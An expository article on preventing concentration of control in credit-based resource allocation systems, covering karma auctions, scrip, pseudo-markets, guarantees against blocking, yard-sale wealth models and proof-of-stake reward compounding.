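# Preventing concentration of control when agents trade credits for future priority

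## How credits buy priority

Some groups share a scarce resource with an artificial currency instead of money. Each member (an "agent", which can be a person, a firm or a computer program) holds credits, which buy priority for the resource and have no use outside the system. An agent spends credits when it needs to go first, and keeps them or earns more when it can wait, so that it can go first another day. Food banks in the United States bid for donated food this way, and Google uses a related scheme to divide machine-learning chips among its teams. Researchers have designed versions for highway lanes, road junctions, ride-hailing and air traffic slots.

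Agents can also accumulate credits. An agent's balance is the number of credits it holds, and a few agents with very large balances may be able to decide who gets the resource and shut others out. Proposed remedies include caps on balances, credits that shrink with age, guaranteed minimum shares, and rules on who may open an account. The effect of each remedy depends on how credits enter and leave an account.

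### Why credits and not money

Money prices already direct a resource to whoever will pay most for it, but willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, and the public tends to notice. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi et al., 2025) gives several examples. The economist William Vickrey conceived congestion pricing for the New York subway in 1952, but Manhattan only began charging drivers for entry in January 2025, at a peak toll of $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed. American drivers nicknamed toll lanes "Lexus lanes". Plans to let internet providers charge websites different rates for bandwidth met opposition from the net neutrality campaign.

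Removing money creates a different problem, because if a controller simply asks drivers how urgent their trips are, they will all exaggerate. Aanund Hylland proved a strong version of this in 1980. Suppose a rule for a single allocation with at least three possible outcomes always makes honesty each agent's best policy, and never misses a chance to make one agent better off without making another worse off. Any such rule amounts to picking an agent by lottery and giving it the outcome it likes best.

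Repetition can give drivers a reason to report their urgency truthfully, as Elokda and colleagues show with a two-day example. A priority lane has room for half the drivers. Each driver gets one token, good for one entry on either day, and on each day has an even chance of low urgency $u_l$ or high urgency $u_h$. A driver with low urgency on day one gains at best $u_l$ by using the token then. The worst case for waiting is that everyone else waits too, so all drivers compete on day two and only half get in. Even then, the expected gain from waiting is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{u_l+u_h}{2}$, which exceeds $u_l$ whenever $u_h > 3u_l$. So if high urgency is more than three times low urgency, it is in the driver's own interest to report low urgency truthfully and give way on day one.

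### One round, step by step

The standard model comes from Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*. "Karma" is their word for credits. A round runs like this:

1. The system draws two agents at random from a large population. They contest one indivisible thing, such as the nearest free driver or the right to cross a junction first.
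2. Each agent knows its own urgency, meaning the cost it bears if it has to give way. It knows neither the urgency nor the balance of its opponent.
3. Each submits a sealed bid, a whole number between 0 and its balance.
4. The higher bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The winner pays its bid, and both balances change accordingly.

Depending on the design, the payment goes either straight to the agent who gave way (pay-to-peer) or into a common pot that the system shares out among all agents (pay-to-pool). Either way, an agent's new balance is its old balance, minus what it paid, plus what it received, and the total number of credits stays constant. The choice affects both efficiency and fairness, as covered in the discussion of redistribution. When there are more agents and more places, the same scheme admits the highest bidders up to capacity, and in some versions every winner pays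 only the lowest winning bid.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three cars, purple, blue and orange, that each start with 9 credits and meet in pairs at junctions. In every encounter, one car is in a hurry and bids 6, while the other is not and bids little. The example uses pay-to-pool and gives each car in an encounter 3 credits back, the amount each would get from a large pool if every winner paid 6 and half the cars won. The last column applies pay-to-peer to the same bids.

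| Encounter | Winner's bid | Loser's bid | Balances under pay-to-pool (purple, blue, orange) | Balances under pay-to-peer (purple, blue, orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |
| 1 | purple, 6 | blue, 2 | 6, 12, 9 | 3, 15, 9 |
| 2 | blue, 6 | orange, 3 | 6, 9, 12 | 3, 9, 15 |
| 3 | orange, 6 | purple, 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |

Each car has gone first in the encounter where it was in a hurry and waited in the other. Suppose, as the 2022 paper does, that waiting is a loss of 10 for a car in a hurry and 1 for a car that isn't. The group's total loss over the three encounters is then 3, compared with an average of 16.5 if coin tosses had decided who went first. Both payment rules return every car's balance to 9 credits, though balances swing twice as far along the way under pay-to-peer. They return to 9 because the cars took turns being in a hurry, whereas a car that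 was never in a hurry would only collect credits.

Why doesn't blue, in no hurry, bid all 9 credits in the first encounter and win? Because it would miss them later. How much it minds depends on its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.98, a round ten rounds away still counts for 0.82 of a round today; with 0.5, it counts for about a thousandth. An agent with urgency $u$, balance $k$ and discount factor $\alpha$ picks the bid $b$ that maximises

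$$-u\cdot \Pr(\text{lose}\mid b) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[V(u',k')],$$

where $V(u',k')$ is the value of entering its next contest with urgency $u'$ and balance $k'$. A higher bid helps with the first term and usually hurts the second. Credits appear only in the second, so a credit is worth exactly what it can do in later rounds. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026), a proposal for trading air traffic slots, rests on the same idea.

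Elokda and colleagues predict a population's behavior by looking for a stationary Nash equilibrium. Each agent follows a rule that sets its bid for each combination of urgency and credit balance. In equilibrium, no agent could do better by switching rules while the others keep theirs, and the distribution of balances across the population stays the same from round to round, even as individual balances change. They prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for any whole-number average balance, provided that the total number of credits is constant and outcomes respond smoothly to the population's behavior. They leave open whether there is only one, and whether agents who learn by trial and error would reach it. The definition doesn't require credits to be spread evenly. If the average balance is 10, at most a tenth of the agents can hold 100 credits or more, but it is arithmetically possible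 for that tenth to hold all the credits.

The simpler equilibrium in the 2025 paper, which looks only at long-run averages, sometimes fails to exist because credits pile up. Elokda and colleagues describe two resources and a population in which most agents prefer the first while a small minority wants only the second. The price of the second can fall so low that a minority agent's regular share of the pool more than covers it, so the agent's balance grows even though it gets the resource every time.

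### Three families of credit system

Agents in the junction example earn credits by giving way. Other systems introduce credits differently, and a rule that prevents hoarding in one system may do harm in another.

Scrip is the oldest of the names and usually refers to credits that agents earn by working for each other. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (Friedman, Halpern and Kash, 2006) addresses file-sharing networks, where free riding was widespread. On one such network, Gnutella, almost 70 percent of users shared no files and the top 1 percent of hosts supplied nearly half the responses. In the paper's model, a randomly chosen agent makes a request each round, and the agents who are able and willing to fulfil it volunteer. One volunteer, picked at random, does the job and loses less than 1 unit of utility, while the requester gains 1 unit and pays the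 worker one credit. The price is fixed, so a requester cannot bid more to signal that a job is urgent. Earning credits takes effort, and agents who have saved enough stop volunteering, which is why caps matter so much in this family of systems.

As in the junction example, an agent earns karma by giving up its turn and nothing else. The food banks' system roughly fits this description. Food banks bid "shares" for donations, winners pay their bids, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the payments in proportion to the number of clients each food bank serves. Elokda and colleagues point out that food banks spend only a small part of their shares on a typical day and save the rest for times when other donations run short. Software agents can also use karma. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026), two agents whose planned routes collide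 compare scores, each the sum of a cost figure and a multiple of the agent's balance. The agent with the lower score has to replan and earns credits, while the other keeps its route and pays. There is no bidding, and a large balance protects its holder automatically, whether or not the conflict matters much to it.

In the third family, an administrator issues the credits. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proposed the original version, now called a pseudo-market, in which people receive budgets of make-believe money and use them to buy probabilities of getting different positions. That market clears once. For repeated allocation, *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general template. Each agent starts with a budget proportional to its entitlement and to the number of rounds ahead. Every round,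 the system runs an auction as if credits were cash and deducts the payments, which are not returned to the agents. Once an agent's balance can no longer cover the largest payment the auction might demand, the system treats all its later reports as zero. Elokda and colleagues object that agents can't recover from an early mistake under such budgets, and that the best bid depends on how much time is left. However, the budgets also help limit concentration of control, because hoarded credits lose all their value when the period ends.

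An administrator can also pay credits out as income. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Google, which allocates several hundred thousand chips. Administrators set each team's rate of credit income. About once a minute, the system prices each type of chip so that demand matches supply, and each team receives as many chips as its bid buys, up to the number it requested. For example, a team that bids 60 credits at a price of 2 gets up to 30 chips. To limit how much a team can draw on its savings, the system caps its bid at a set multiple of its income and requires that it be able to sustain the bid for 120 minutes. Google reports that chips of one popular type were in use 93 percent of the time in this system and 75 percent in a comparable pool with fixed assignments. The gap is wide, though the comparison was not randomized.

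Google's administrators can create credits at will. If the company gives a business unit total purchasing weight $W$ and the unit mints $C$ credits per unit of time, each credit is worth $W/C$ on the company-wide market. Doubling $C$ halves the value of every credit in the unit, including saved ones. In a closed system, by contrast, the total number of credits is fixed, so one agent's balance can grow only if other balances shrink.

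The name "karma" can mislead readers of this literature. A computing system by Vuppalapati and colleagues (2023) is also called Karma, but there a credit always buys the same quantity of the resource. Sivan and colleagues show that fixed prices can waste value. Suppose two agents each want both of the two units available in each of two rounds. The first agent values a unit at 1 in round one and at almost nothing in round two, and the second agent has the opposite preference. With fixed prices and honest requests, the two agents' requests are identical, so the system splits every round equally and each agent ends with a value of barely more than 1. If each agent took both units in the round it values more, each would have 2.

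### Measuring concentration

Concentration means that a large part of all credits, or of the resource itself, is in few hands. Two measures cover most purposes. The top share is the largest balance divided by the total. The Gini coefficient looks at the whole list: it takes the average gap between all pairs of balances, relative to the mean. For $n$ balances $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$,

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

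It is 0 when all balances are equal and $(n-1)/n$ when one agent holds everything.

Suppose five agents have balances of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, for a total of 50 and a mean of 10. The gaps between the ten distinct pairs add up to 120, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is $G = 240/500 = 0.48$, against a maximum of 0.8 for five agents. The top share is 30/50, or 60 percent. If the balances are instead 2, 2, 2, 22 and 22, the Gini coefficient is still 0.48, but the top share drops to 44 percent, and the two rich agents can obstruct each other. For questions about control, the top share is often more informative than the Gini coefficient.

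Both measures work equally well for the resource if we count rounds won instead of credits held. Elokda and colleagues instead report the standard deviation, across agents, of the fraction of contests each agent wins. This captures unequal access to the resource but not unequal credit balances.

A single reading of any of these measures can mislead. After the first encounter in the junction example, pay-to-peer leaves balances of 3, 15 and 9, with a Gini coefficient of 0.30 and a top share of 56 percent. Two encounters later, the coefficient is 0. Blue was briefly rich because it had just given way, and it spent the credits at the next junction.

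## When a large balance becomes control

An agent has control if it can decide who gets the resource in contested rounds, meaning those that at least two agents want, including by shutting others out. Blue's brief wealth didn't give it that power. You can't tell from balances alone whether an agent has control, because that also depends on what a win costs, how many rounds the other agents want, and where the payments go.

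Heavy use alone is not control. An agent that wins 700 of 1,000 rounds with a bid of 1 because nobody else bids has not shut anyone out.

Saving up for an urgent need can briefly look like control. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, give an example with three agents who each put one unit of a resource into a shared pool in each of three rounds. Agents 1 and 2 want two units every round. Agent 3 wants nothing in the first two rounds and six units in the third. A rule that evens out each round separately gives agents 1 and 2 a total of 4 units each and agent 3 only 1. Zahedi and Freeman would instead give lenders priority in recovering what they lent. If agents 1 and 2 split the pool evenly in the first two rounds, agent 3 enters the third with 2 credits and the others owe 1 each. Agent 3 then gets all three units, which brings everyone's total to 3.

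In that last round, agent 3 holds the only positive balance and takes the entire resource. Its balance then falls to zero, so it can't repeat this. By contrast, an agent with control can shut others out round after round, even when they bid seriously.

### What 600 credits can buy

Suppose five labs share a microscope for 1,000 rounds. Lab A holds 600 of the 1,000 credits, and the other four labs hold 100 each. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and those credits leave the system. A wins ties, which keeps the numbers round.

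At a price of 1, A can take 600 rounds. If the other labs bid 2 for the rounds they want, A can take only 300. Whether that amounts to control depends on how many rounds they want. If they want 200, A can block all of them and still have 200 credits left. If they want 500, A runs out after blocking 300, and the others take the remaining 200, spending all 400 of their credits. Bidding high reduces the number of rounds A can block, but it also uses up the smaller labs' credits faster.

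The figure of 300 depends on A knowing which rounds the others want. With sealed bids and unpredictable needs, A must also bid 2 in rounds where nobody opposes it, and it pays the full 2 each time. Suppose the others want 400 of the 1,000 rounds, scattered at random. A's credits still buy 300 rounds, but the others wanted only about 120 of them.

The answer changes again if some of A's payments come back to it. The table shows how many rounds in a row A can take at a price of 2 before its balance reaches zero.

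| Where payments go | Credits returned to A per round | Rounds in a row A can take | Other labs' total when A runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the system | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| To a lab that gave way (pay-to-peer) | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| To a pool, shared equally among the five labs | 0.4 | 375 | 1,000 |
| To a pool, with 60 percent going to A | 1.2 | 750 | 1,000 |

The last row could arise if the pool pays out by size, as the food banks' system does using number of clients. The table assumes that the other labs keep bidding 2, but in the lower three rows A's payments make them richer. After 100 blocked rounds under pay-to-peer, A has 400 credits and the others have 600, so they can bid more and A's run will probably end early.

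More generally, let $H$ be A's starting balance, $p$ the price of a round and $w$ the share of every payment that goes to A, whoever made it. Over $N$ rounds sold at that price, A has $H + wpN$ credits to spend, which pay for

$$\frac{H}{p} + wN$$

rounds. The starting balance buys a fixed number of rounds, whereas the returning payments buy a fixed share of all rounds. With an equal five-way split ($w = 0.2$) and a price of 2, A can take 500 of the first 1,000 rounds, but only 2,300 of the first 10,000. Its share drifts down towards 20 percent, however rich it was at the start. A large balance therefore gives temporary control unless something keeps refilling it, for example a rule under which $w$ grows with the balance.

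### One agent holds every credit

Credits can become highly concentrated without giving their holder much control, as a case from Elokda and colleagues shows. If the agents in the junction game have a discount factor of 0, they care only about the current round, so they have no reason to save and bid their whole balance every time. Under pay-to-peer, the richer of two agents wins and hands its entire balance to the poorer one, which then holds both balances. As this repeats across the population, all the credits end up with a single agent.

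If one agent holds all the credits in a population of 200, the size Elokda and colleagues simulated, the top share is 100 percent and the Gini coefficient is 0.995, the highest possible value. Yet a random draw of two agents includes the holder only 1 percent of the time. In the other 99 percent of contests, both agents have no credits and bid 0, so a coin toss decides. When the holder is drawn, it wins and gives all its credits to its opponent. Elokda and colleagues report that the system performs like coin tossing in both efficiency and fairness of access.

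The holder of a large balance decides one contest, and then somebody else holds the credits. The concentration is still wasteful, because an agent with no credits can't show that it is in a hurry, but it gives nobody control.

An agent that spends its credits slowly would keep its advantage longer. Suppose the average balance is 10 and one of the 200 agents holds all 2,000 credits. It could bid 1, beat any opponent who has none, and give away only one credit each time. It would win nearly all its own contests for a long while, but those are 1 percent of the total, and it would have no influence over the rest. The same balance is far more dangerous if all 200 agents want one telescope every night. If payments leave the system, the agent could win 2,000 nights in a row by bidding 1 each night.

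### What an agent can secure however the others bid

We can also assess control by asking how much an agent who might be shut out can secure if everyone else is trying to stop it.

Deciding when a large balance becomes control requires a benchmark. *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) compares what an agent gets with its ideal utility. This is what the agent would get if it had no competition and could choose the rounds it values most, up to a share of the resource proportional to its starting credits. For a lab that starts with 100 of the 1,000 credits, that is the value of its 100 best rounds. The benchmark doesn't require comparing one agent's values with another's, which would be hard without money.

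Gorokh and colleagues study a Fisher market, in which buyers spend fixed budgets of credits. They repeat the market over many periods and sell each item in a first-price auction. They prove that every agent can secure half its ideal utility, minus a shortfall that vanishes as the number of periods grows, whatever the other agents do. The agent doesn't need to know anyone else's preferences or strategy, but the theorem assumes that preferences are independent random draws.

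Taking turns can give agents much less than half of their ideal utility. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, consider $n$ agents who each need the resource in a random $1/n$ of the rounds. Under a fixed rota, an agent needs the resource on only $1/n$ of its turns, so with 100 agents, each gets about 1 percent of its ideal utility.

The microscope example can be used to sketch the proof for one-round needs. Lab B holds 100 credits and the other four labs together hold 900. B bids 2 credits in the tenth of rounds it values most and doesn't bid in the rest.

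1. To block B, somebody has to pay at least 2. The other labs' 900 credits can therefore block at most 450 rounds, which leaves at least 550 open.
2. The others can't tell in advance which rounds B will value. About a tenth of the open rounds, or 55, are therefore among B's best.
3. B's 100 credits pay for 50 rounds at a price of 2, so it gets about 50 of its 100 best rounds.

These counts vary by chance, and Banerjee and colleagues devote most of their technical work to bounding that variation when opponents can react to everything that has happened so far.

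B's choice of bid is a compromise. A higher bid makes blocking more expensive but drains B's own balance. If B has a share $\alpha$ of all credits and bids $r$, it secures a fraction

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{r},\; 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{r}\right\}$$

of its ideal utility, ignoring the effects of luck. The first term is B's budget limit and the second is the others' power to block. The two are equal at $r = 2-\alpha$, which secures $1/(2-\alpha)$. That is barely more than half for a very small agent and 53 percent for lab B.

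### Long bookings and random bids

Telescope time and gene sequencing often come in blocks that nobody can interrupt. A plain first-price auction fails in this setting because an agent can book a long block for few credits when demand is low and keep out everyone who turns up later. Suppose the other agents keep booking 20 rounds at a time at a price of 1 credit per round. Under Banerjee and colleagues' bound, an agent that has a tenth of the credits and needs single rounds at random times could get no more than about 15 percent of its ideal utility. The other agents gain control by making long bookings, and none of them needs an unusually large balance to do it.

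The proposed remedy is a minimum price of 2 credits per round for bookings longer than one round. This again lets every agent secure half its ideal utility. But the microscope may stand idle, because 1,000 credits can pay for only 500 rounds if every request is for more than one round.

When needs last many rounds, no mechanism can guarantee every agent more than half of its ideal utility. Banerjee and colleagues show this with a large population of agents who each need the resource rarely but for a long time. The average wait until some agent needs it is about as long as the booking that follows, so the resource is in use only half the time, but the agents' ideal utilities add up to full use.

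For one-round needs, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) prove in *Online Resource Sharing* that an agent can do better by randomizing its bids, securing $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 59 percent. If an agent always bids 2, blockers know what they need to pay. If the bid is random, they sometimes pay too much and sometimes lose.

The figure comes from a calculation for an agent with a very small share of the credits. Suppose it draws its bid uniformly between 0 and $c$ in each of its good rounds. There is one credit in the system per round, so the others can afford to bid 1 in every round, which beats the agent's bid with probability $1/c$. The agent wins the other $1-1/c$ of its good rounds and pays an average of $(c^2-1)/2c$ per good round, counting lost rounds as zero. Its budget is also one credit per good round. Setting the average payment equal to 1 gives $c = 1+\sqrt{2}$, so the agent wins a fraction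 $1-1/c = 2-\sqrt{2}$ of its good rounds. If the others bid less, the agent wins more often and runs out of credits early, but it still wins at least this fraction.

Lin and colleagues also show that a bidding rule that ignores the agent's remaining balance can't secure more than 3/5, and that no mechanism can guarantee every agent more than $1-1/e$, about 63 percent. The second limit follows from a case in which $n$ agents each need the resource in a random $1/n$ of the rounds. When $n$ is large, nobody needs it in about 37 percent of rounds, while in others several agents need it at once and only one can have it.

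### Collusion, predictable needs and unequal budgets

Collusion doesn't lower these guarantees, because the proofs treat all the other agents as one opponent with a pooled budget. Lab B's guarantee is the same whether A holds 600 credits or six separate labs hold 100 each. Collusion can still take away anything B was getting above the guarantee. In ordinary competition, the other labs spend their credits on their own best rounds, and B may do much better than half.

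*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025) notes that strategies guaranteeing each agent a minimum need not form an equilibrium, so an agent may gain by abandoning its safe strategy when everyone else sticks to theirs. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) distinguishes the fraction an agent gets in equilibrium from the fraction it can secure against colluding adversaries. The two sometimes coincide. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) cites a result by Csóka and colleagues about games in which each player can secure some utility on its own. If no outcome gives one player more than its secured utility without giving another less, every Nash equilibrium gives the players exactly their secured utilities.

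This result depends heavily on the assumption that needs are unpredictable. Suppose lab B needs every tenth round, and everyone knows it. Lab A can save its 600 credits for those 100 rounds and bid 6 in each. With 100 credits, B can outbid A at most 16 times, compared with the 50 or so rounds it could secure when A had to guess. Real needs often follow a calendar, so this assumption seems to me the most likely to fail in practice.

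The proof also relies on payments leaving the system, since otherwise blockers can spend the same credits twice. If a pool returns every payment in five equal shares, the four labs opposing B get back 1.6 of every 2 credits they pay. They could block all 1,000 rounds at a bid of 2 for a net cost of 400 credits. B would collect those 400 credits along the way and could start bidding more, but the argument for one half no longer holds. The theorem of Banerjee and colleagues therefore doesn't cover the junction game or other systems where credits circulate.

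Zahedi and Freeman offer a different floor, which needs no assumption about randomness. If a rule meets their fairness conditions and wastes nothing, an agent that reports its needs truthfully gets at least as much in total as it would from using only its own contribution, whatever the others report. The floor applies to the running total, so an agent in debt can get less than its contribution in a single round, or even nothing, as agents 1 and 2 did in the third round of the example. Their model also counts every unit an agent needs as equally valuable, which leaves out urgency.

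When budgets are unequal, small agents can face a larger shortfall due to luck. For one-round needs, Banerjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on this shortfall that is proportional to $1/(\beta\sqrt{T})$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\beta$ is the fraction of rounds the agent would ideally use. An agent with a tenth of the fraction needs a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee, though the actual shortfall may be smaller than the bound.

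The bigger problem is that the guarantee is a fraction of an amount that depends on the agent's credits. If the five labs started with 200 credits each, every lab could secure about 111 of its 200 best rounds. With 600 credits for A and 100 for each of the others, A can secure about 429 of its 600 best rounds, and each small lab about 53 of its 100. Each small lab's percentage is only slightly lower than under the equal split, but it can count on less than half as many rounds. A lab that starts with no credits has an ideal utility of zero, so its guarantee is also zero.

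## Concentration through chance and returns on balances

In the microscope example, lab A started with 600 credits, but large balances can also arise among agents who start out equal, have the same needs and face fair odds.

### The yard-sale model

Physicists who study inequality use a model in which agents' wealth changes only through random transfers between them. Chakraborti proposed it in 2002, and Hayes named it the yard-sale model. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea behind it. Two people who swap things of equal value are no richer or poorer afterwards, but if one misjudges the value, some wealth changes hands. The amount is a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth, because people usually risk less than they own. A fair coin decides who gains.

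Suppose two agents have 100 credits each and stake 20 percent of the poorer agent's balance on each coin toss. The first toss moves 20 credits and leaves them with 120 and 80, so the next stake is 16. If the first winner loses the second toss, the balances are 104 and 96. Each agent has won once, but the first winner is 8 credits ahead.

While an agent is the poorer of the two, a win multiplies its balance by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. A win and a loss, in either order, multiply it by 0.96. If the agent with 80 credits wins exactly half of the next 100 tosses without ever catching up, it ends with about 10 credits. As the gap widens, the richer agent risks a smaller share of its balance. At 180 and 20 credits, the stake is 4 credits, which is 20 percent of the poorer agent's balance and about 2 percent of the richer agent's. The poorer agent would then need nine straight wins to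 take the lead.

The coin is still fair, and each agent's expected balance after a toss is the same as its balance before it. Under these rules, one agent is certain to end up with nearly all 200 credits. The first winner, with 120 credits, must have a 60 percent chance of being that agent, since otherwise its expected final balance would not be 120. It therefore finishes ahead more often than not, but it can easily lose its lead.

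The same happens in a large population, where one agent eventually holds everything. Boghosian and colleagues cite their earlier proof that, without redistribution, the Gini coefficient in this model never falls and approaches its maximum over time. It does fall in the two-agent example, from 0.10 to 0.02 on the second toss, but such reversals average out in a large population.

This result depends on whose balance sets the stake. In a model that Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner studied in 1998, the loser gives up a fraction of its own wealth. If that fraction is one fifth and the balances are 120 and 80, the richer agent either loses 24 credits or gains 16, for an average loss of 4. If it loses, the balances become 96 and 104, and the agent that won the first toss is behind. Balances still vary in this version, but each toss tends to bring them closer together.

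The yard-sale result also assumes that anyone can trade with anyone. *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution* (Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti, 2025) simulates agents who trade only with their neighbors in a random network. Wealth gathered in local centers instead of going to one agent. The paper also cites a result by Börgers and Greengard that, in a broad class of such networks, two wealthy agents can't be neighbors. Local concentration may be enough for control if the resource is also local, like a road junction that the same few drivers use every day.

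### A coin that favors the richer agent

Rich agents may also get better odds. This bias in the coin towards whichever agent is richer at the time is called wealth-attained advantage. In a 2007 version by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer agent's chance of winning is a fixed amount above one half, however small its lead. Boghosian and colleagues make the bias proportional to the difference in wealth. If the richer agent has a 55 percent chance of winning when the two agents' wealth is 120 and 80, its chance at 104 and 96 is 51 percent under the proportional rule but still 55 percent under the fixed rule.

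With either rule, being richer now raises an agent's expected balance. When the balances are 120 and 80, the richer agent has a 55 percent chance of winning 16 credits and a 45 percent chance of losing 16, so it gains an average of 1.6 credits per toss.

Since one agent ends up with everything even when the coin is fair, the bias matters mainly for how fast this happens and how hard it is to prevent. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derive an equation for the richest agent's share of all wealth, $c$, under the proportional rule. Without redistribution it reduces to

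$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \zeta\,c\,(1-c),$$

where $\zeta$ is the strength of the bias. Growth is slow at first, fastest when the agent holds half of everything, and slow again near the end. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes as long as going from 50 percent to 99 percent. A tax on balances can stop this process if the rate is high enough, as covered in the discussion of redistribution.

### Rewards in proportion to the balance

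A balance can also grow without any bets if holding credits brings in more credits. Through this compounding, an agent gains faster the more it holds. The most thoroughly studied example comes from blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain together. At regular intervals, the system chooses a participant to add the next block of transactions and pays it in new coins. Bitcoin uses "proof of work", in which the first computer to solve a puzzle adds the block, so the odds depend on computing power. "Proof of stake", which needs far less energy, chooses at random in proportion to holdings, so a participant with 30 percent of the coins has a 30 percent chance of being chosen.

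These coins trade for money, so they are not credits in the sense used here, but the same mathematics applies to any system that rewards large balances in the same way. The model is a Pólya urn, which starts with one ball for each coin and a different color for each holder. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back along with another of the same color.

Suppose an agent has a share $\pi$ of $N$ coins and the reward is $R$ coins. With probability $\pi$ it wins the reward, and its share becomes $(\pi N+R)/(N+R)$. Otherwise the share falls to $\pi N/(N+R)$. Its expected share is therefore

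$$\frac{\pi(\pi N+R)+(1-\pi)\pi N}{N+R}=\pi.$$

A large holder wins more often than a small one, but it also loses more of its share each time somebody else wins, and the two effects cancel exactly.

An agent's expected share stays the same under any reward schedule fixed in advance, but the possible outcomes can be close together or far apart. If the reward is 1 coin, an agent with 1 of 3 coins will hold either 50 or 25 percent after one draw, while an agent with 100 of 300 coins will hold either 33.6 or 33.2 percent.

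To find the long-run spread, we can follow the quantity $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is zero when the agent has all the coins or none. Each reward multiplies its expected value by $1-(R/N_t)^2$, where $N_t$ is the total number of coins after reward $t$. If we count coins in units of one reward, then $N_t=N+t$, and the product of these factors over all future rewards is $N/(N+1)$. The variance of the final share is the amount by which $\pi(1-\pi)$ is expected to fall, so

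$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi_\infty)=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{N+1}.$$

*Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) obtains the same formula from the full distribution of final shares. For an agent that starts with one third of the coins, the standard deviation of its final share is about 0.24 if the initial pool is worth 3 rewards and about 0.027 if it is worth 300. With the smaller pool, the agent has a 25 percent chance of ending up with more than half of all coins and a 19 percent chance of ending up with less than a tenth.

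Shares stabilize under a constant reward because each reward is a smaller part of the total than the one before. *Do the Rich Get Richer?* (2021) uses the same fact in its proofs, where the effect of a block on an agent's share is roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks so far. The early draws therefore cause most of the concentration, and later draws have too little effect to reverse it. In the yard-sale model, by contrast, the stake stays the same fraction of the poorer agent's balance, so shares keep changing until that balance is almost gone.

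Proof of work shows that luck alone doesn't cause concentration. Suppose an agent has a third of the computing power and doesn't reinvest its winnings in computers. Its chance of winning each block is one third, whatever happened before, so over many blocks it collects very close to a third of the rewards.

The spread of shares matters for control because some powers require a minimum share. Tang (2022), in *Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol*, cites a result by Bagaria and colleagues that anyone with more than about 27 percent of the stake can attempt to spend the same coins twice. Suppose ten participants with equal skill and patience start with one coin each, and the reward is one coin. In the long run, every possible division of the coins among them is equally likely, so there is about a 55 percent chance that one of them ends up above the threshold. If each starts with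 100 coins instead, the chance is practically zero.

### Small holders

Roşu and Saleh conclude that poorer holders have more stable shares than richer ones, which is true in percentage points but not relative to the share each holder starts with. With an initial pool of 100 rewards, the standard deviation of the final share is about 1 percentage point for an agent that starts with 1 percent, and about 3 points for one that starts with 10 percent. The standard deviation is therefore about as large as the smaller agent's entire starting share, but less than a third of the larger agent's.

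Tang therefore looks at the ratio of the final share to the initial share. With constant rewards and a large total pool, this ratio is close to 1 for an agent that starts with many times the reward. An agent that starts with one reward's worth of coins has about a 39 percent chance of losing at least half its share and a 14 percent chance of at least doubling it. For an agent that starts with a tenth of a reward, Tang's formula implies roughly a two in three chance of losing at least 90 percent of its share. Its expected share is unchanged because an early win would multiply its balance by eleven. But its first win will probably come too late to make up for the share it has already lost.

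Small holders can protect themselves by combining their coins and splitting the rewards. In *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018) calculate that if an agent with 1 percent of the coins joins a group that holds half of them, the standard deviation of the agent's share falls by about 90 percent. Pooling therefore spreads coins more evenly, but it also concentrates control, because the group acts as one participant and whoever runs it gets to add half of all blocks.

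### Increasing the reward as the pool grows

Fanti and colleagues propose a reward schedule that reduces the spread for everyone. Since a reward does the most damage when the pool is small, they start with small rewards and increase them as the pool grows. If the initial pool is 1 and the system will pay out $R$ coins over $T$ blocks, the reward for block $n$ is

$$r(n)=(1+R)^{n/T}-(1+R)^{(n-1)/T}.$$

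Each reward is then the same percentage of the existing pool. For example, to grow a pool from 10 coins to 80 over three blocks, the system would pay 10, 20 and 40 coins, instead of 23.3 each time. Fanti and colleagues prove that no other schedule with the same total and number of blocks gives a smaller variance, however the coins were divided at the start.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical proof-of-stake version of Bitcoin that uses its early figures, an initial pool of 50 coins and a reward of 50 coins per block. After 1,000 blocks with constant rewards, the share of an agent that started with one third of the coins has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the agent could easily have nearly all the coins or nearly none. Under the geometric schedule, the standard deviation is about 0.10.

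Roşu and Saleh confirm that this schedule is best over a fixed period but object to what happens later. If rewards keep growing at the same rate, each one moves shares by as much as the last, so shares never settle. Tang calls the eventual result "chaotic centralization," in which one agent ends up with all the coins and each agent's chance of being that one equals its initial share. The yard-sale model with a fair coin has the same outcome.

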